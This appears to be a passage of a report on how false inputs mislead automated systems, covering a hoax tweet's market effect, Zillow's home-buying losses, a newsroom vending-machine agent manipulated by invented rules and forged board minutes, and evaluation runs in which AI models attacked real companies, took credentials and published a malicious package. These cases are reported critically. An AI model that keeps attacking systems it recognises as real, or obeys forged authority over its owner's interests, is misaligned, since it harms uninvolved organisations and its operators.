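The fall briefly removed about $140 billion from the value of US shares, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*, but investors as a whole did not lose that amount. Those who held their shares throughout lost nothing, and the S&P 500 index of large companies ended the day about 1 per cent higher. Someone who sold $10,000 of the fund at the bottom and bought it back after the recovery would have lost about $95, and whoever bought those shares from them would have gained about as much.

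Selling may have been reasonable, given what traders knew. If a real attack would lower share prices by 5 per cent, prices should fall by 1 per cent on a report with a 20 per cent chance of being true. The Associated Press had a good reputation, and Carrier Management (2013) notes that earlier hoaxes had come from new accounts, which were easier to suspect. But no other news organisation had reported explosions. One gold trader told Reuters that he withdrew all his offers to buy and sell until he knew what was happening. He may have missed some trades, but he avoided acting on a false report.

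Some traders earn money by posting standing offers to buy and sell shares. When bad news arrives, others sell to them at the old price unless they withdraw their offers in time. Baldauf and Mollner found that faster traders were better at withdrawing their offers during the hoax, which gave them an advantage over slower ones. They valued the shares at their price just before the hoax was exposed, because they wanted to learn how traders respond to real news. By that measure, a slow trader who had bought at the old price made a loss, but most of it would have disappeared if the trader had kept the shares for a few more minutes.

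Accounts conflict over who started the selling. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) attributes it to a program that searched news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Fortune (2013) reports that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people sold first and programs joined in as prices fell. He said the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, although most such programs respond within thousandths of a second. R&D World, reporting on a later study of the crash, concludes that nobody knows for certain. Firstpost reports that Gary Gensler, who headed the US derivatives regulator, nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to consider regulating automated trading.

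A program that searches for keywords and one that sells when prices fall both follow fixed rules, although their owners want profits. A false report can also trigger the second kind without reaching it. If the report causes the price to fall, the program responds to that real fall, because price is its only input.

### Zillow's offers for homes

The American property company Zillow ran a programme that bought, renovated and resold homes. To set its offers, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. According to WRAL TechWire, Zillow told shareholders that it wanted to be a "market maker, not a market risk taker", and that its limits for the result on each home were plus or minus 2 per cent. It was therefore not trying to maximise its profit on each home.

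Between July and September 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme. It also lowered the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. This is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, or 8 per cent of the average price of the homes it sold.

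Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the closure of Zillow Offers on the difficulty of forecasting home prices. The economist Ali Wolf said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that the pandemic had broken economists' models. A broken model could overestimate the prices of most homes at the same time.

But a company can overpay even if its estimates are right on average, for a reason similar to the optimizer's curse. Suppose every home is worth $400,000, and half of the company's offers are $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If owners know what their homes are worth, they accept only the high offers, and the company overpays by $20,000 every time. To tell whether its losses came from the model or from owners' choices, Zillow would have to compare its estimates for the homes it bought with those for homes whose owners refused to sell. If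 the estimates were too high by the same amount in both groups, the model caused the loss. If they were too high only for the homes it bought, the owners' choices explain the loss.

The cost of the error also depends on which losses one counts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports a loss of more than $380 million for the quarter, and Zillow's accounts show a pre-tax loss of $422 million for the part of the company that bought and sold homes. Both figures include costs that accurate forecasts would not have removed. Even the $304 million is not strictly a decision loss, because some of the purchases may have been sensible when Zillow made them if prices turned out lower than anyone could reasonably have expected.

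Zillow's rapid growth made the error more expensive. Its revenue from reselling homes was more than six times that of a year earlier, and it was buying about three homes for each one it sold, so it made most of its purchases before any resale could show that its estimates were too high. When it recognised the problem, Zillow still had homes under contract, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

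### Forged board papers and a vending machine

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let Claudius, an LLM agent based on Anthropic's Claude, run a vending machine in its newsroom. It ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers by chat. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the trial in an article republished by To Vima.

The agent had instructions to generate profits, but this did not make it a profit maximiser. Extracts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison describe an earlier trial at Anthropic's office in which the agent bought metal cubes to resell at a loss.

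At the newspaper, a journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and must stop charging for goods. The rule was invented, but Claudius cut all its prices to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation and a live fish and gave them away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt, although the staff later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic moved Claudius to a newer model and added a second agent to supervise it. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then another journalist sent it a forged document about the company's legal purpose and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the supervisor, which eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

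The forged papers probably changed Claudius's decision, because it had been refusing similar requests before it received them, but they may not have been the only cause. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which built the system, suggested that the growing record of conversations had made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. In the earlier office trial, customers without forged papers had talked the agent into giving goods away.

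The false minutes changed what the agent thought its owner wanted, so the margin between charging and not charging offered no protection, as with prompt injection. The supervisor offered little protection because it learned of the board's decision only from Claudius. The small budget and stock limited the loss.

### Models that were told they had no internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that the network was a simulation and that they had no internet access. The second statement was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations,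 three in all.

In four of the six runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The false instruction can explain why the attacks began, but it does not fully explain why the model continued after recognising that the system was real.

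In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which was the correct date. When real computers began to install the package, the model assumed they were part of the exercise too.

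In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then identified the machine as belonging to an account unconnected to the test, inferred that the target was real, and stopped.

The three models received the same false statement and responded differently to signs that it was false. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The company also thinks the models might have behaved differently if their instructions had mentioned internet access or listed the systems they could attack. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. It was discussing an outside review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

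A model in this position needs to be very sure that its target is simulated. Suppose attacking a simulated system gains 1 point and attacking a real one loses 1,000. The attack is worthwhile only if the model is more than 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent, sure that the system is simulated. Instructions that correctly describe a target as simulated 99 times in 100 would not justify it, and even weak signs that the target is real should make the model stop.

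The package then became a manipulated input for other systems. It was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The hidden code sent the company's login details to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security software automatically removed the package, which limited the number of affected systems.

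### What incident reports leave out

The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them only because it searched old records after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. False inputs that do no harm are even less likely to be discovered, so reported cases are a poor guide to how often false inputs cause damage.

Suppose 10,000 false inputs reach automated systems, and 100 of them cause harm. If people report 90 per cent of the harmful cases and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, there will be 90 reports of harmful cases and about 10 of harmless ones. About 90 per cent of the reports would then involve harm, although only 1 per cent of the false inputs caused any.

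Aviation keeps better records than most industries. Investigators found that the fault on the Qantas flight had occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of use. The other two faults did not cause a sudden drop, and one of them, in 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. But with only three cases, the share of such faults that lead to an accident could plausibly be anything from 1 to 91 per cent.

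A record can also omit the most important detail. The 737 MAX crew who landed safely reported some of their problems to the maintenance staff in writing but, according to Indonesia's accident investigators, did not mention that they had needed to switch off the tail motor. The aircraft flew again the next morning and crashed.

Some harm goes unreported because nobody recognises it. For example, if a false endorsement leads a shopping agent to pay 5 per cent too much for headphones, the shopper may not notice, because the headphones work and the receipt looks ordinary.

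Incidents are also difficult to count over time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the vending machine as incident 1313 and dates it 18 December 2025, the day the *Wall Street Journal* published its article. The losses began in November, but the editors could not tell on which day. They recorded the trial as financial harm, while Anthropic, which had set it up to find weaknesses, considered the results useful.
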